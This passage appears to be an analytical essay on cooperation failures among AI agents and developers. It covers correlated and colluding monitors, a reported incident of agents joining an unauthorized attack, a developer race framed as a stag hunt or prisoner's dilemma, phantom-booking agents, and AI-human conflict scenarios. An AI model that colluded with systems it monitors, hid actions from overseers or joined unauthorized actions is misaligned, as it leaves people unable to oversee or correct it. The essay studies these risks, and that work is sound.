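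Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of harmful actions get past both. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, 10 percent still do. If they collude with the system they are checking, they may report nothing.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorized attack in July 2026. The case suggests that similar agents can coordinate without anyone planning it, and that their coordination can itself be the danger.

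More capable agents would find it easier to collude and to hide it. Some remedies for conflict could also make collusion worse. For example, agents that can inspect one another's code and make binding promises can use these abilities to hide things from their overseers as well as to keep treaties. Developers could reduce the risk by using different underlying models for different tasks, though agents that have less in common would also find honest teamwork harder.

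### The race among developers

Companies that build AI also have a cooperation problem. Critch's examples include a race to the bottom on safety, in which a company that keeps its standards while others drop theirs falls behind. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, present the pace of development as a shared problem and call for verification and coordination.

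Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Amodei and Altman already understand the problem, so they need more than a better explanation of it.

What AI developers need in order to slow down depends on what each would do if it were sure its rivals would slow down. If it would slow down too, the race is a stag hunt. Suppose a developer gets 4 if all slow down, and 3 if it races while the others slow down. If any rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. It should then slow down only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do so is more than 50 percent. With five rivals deciding independently, each would have to be about 87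 percent likely to slow down. Outside evaluators could give each developer that confidence by showing it what the others are doing.

If a developer would rather race ahead while its rivals slow down, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, evaluators could detect a breach of an agreement to slow down, but someone would also have to penalize it. We can't tell which game developers are in from their public support for pacing, because a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to slow down.

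### Training against a fixed world

Trivedi and colleagues trace many of these problems to how developers train AI systems. Developers use stored text, fixed measures of success and fixed tests, none of which respond to what the system does. Training therefore assumes that an action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$ with a fixed probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. After release, people, institutions and other AI systems respond to the system, so the probability becomes $P_\pi(s' \mid s, a)$, which also depends on the system's own strategy $\pi$. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the faster others change their behaviour and destroy the pattern.

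Trivedi and colleagues give the example of three AI reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't dine out even though tables are empty. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that even an extremely capable system built this way is unlikely to be cooperative.

Different training might not solve the problem in this example. A system that had practised against rivals would learn to expect phantom bookings, but it could still make them to help its user. Charging a deposit for each booking would give it a reason to stop. Trivedi and colleagues also want developers to treat institutions as part of the design, and that seems more important here than the training method.

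Their argument is strongest for a system that can predict everything except how others will respond to its own release. A real system might learn about those responses from what it has read. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, language models that reason well cooperated with partners that rewarded cooperation and mostly defected against exploitative ones. Training with partners that adapt is not enough, since Hanabi agents trained that way did very badly with partners they had not trained with.

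### Sorting the scenarios

The table applies the capability test to each scenario.

| Scenario | Main cause | Would better reasoning remove it? | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with different rules block an emergency vehicle | Missing convention | Mostly, if they have time to talk | Hammond and colleagues |
| Trading programs make a market crash worse | Fast feedback | Not reliably, since each may sell sooner | Hammond and colleagues |
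| AI and humanity disagree about who would win a war | Misperception and private information | Partly | Goldstein |
| Humanity attacks before AI grows stronger | Inability to commit | Hardly at all | Goldstein |
| A limited war becomes total | Lack of assurance and focal points | Mostly, if the sides can talk and believe each other | Goldstein |
| Automated companies destroy what humans need | Lack of enforcement (Critch) or misaligned goals (Christiano) | Hardly at all | Critch |
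| Humans gradually lose influence | Falling dependence on humans | No, and it may speed this up | Kulveit and colleagues |
| AI monitors collude with the systems they check | Cooperation that harms others | No, it makes this easier | Hammond and colleagues |
| Developers race to build more capable AI | Lack of assurance or enforcement | Partly | Amodei |
| Reservation systems make phantom bookings | Lack of enforcement | Hardly at all | Trivedi and colleagues |

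### Which abilities will arrive first?

Optimists can accept most of this table and still expect few catastrophes, because capable agents could build whatever they needed to cooperate. In the debate over Critch's stories, some argued that AI systems loyal to their owners would design better ways to bargain. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if its rivals might do the same. They could do this by merging into a joint successor, for example.

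Clifton replies that AI systems may become able to do harm before they become able to commit and disclose. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict but unable to examine a rival's inner workings or study their own reasoning well enough to foresee the conflict. They would then be little better than humans at solving information and commitment problems. In the capability test, every party's reasoning improves at once, so the test can't show what happens while some abilities are still missing.

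This order has a precedent in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union built Perimeter, an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack disabled the country's leaders. A machine could help make a threat binding decades before any AI system could prove that it would keep a treaty. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that groups of AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle, and that many results on credible commitment between AI systems were still theoretical.

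The total risk depends on how long the gap lasts. If the chance of a catastrophic conflict is 5 percent in each year of the gap, the total risk is about 14 percent over three years and 40 percent over ten. AI systems that speed up research on verification could shorten the gap, but they could also speed up research on weapons. Even a one-year gap might include many dangerous decisions if the agents act much faster than people.

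People can influence the order too, for example by keeping AI systems out of nuclear command until there are reliable ways to verify promises. Human supervision alone may not be enough. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

Clifton points out that even if the tools for commitment arrive in time, agents could still make incompatible commitments. Developers would therefore need to work on how agents choose commitments as well as how reliably they keep them.
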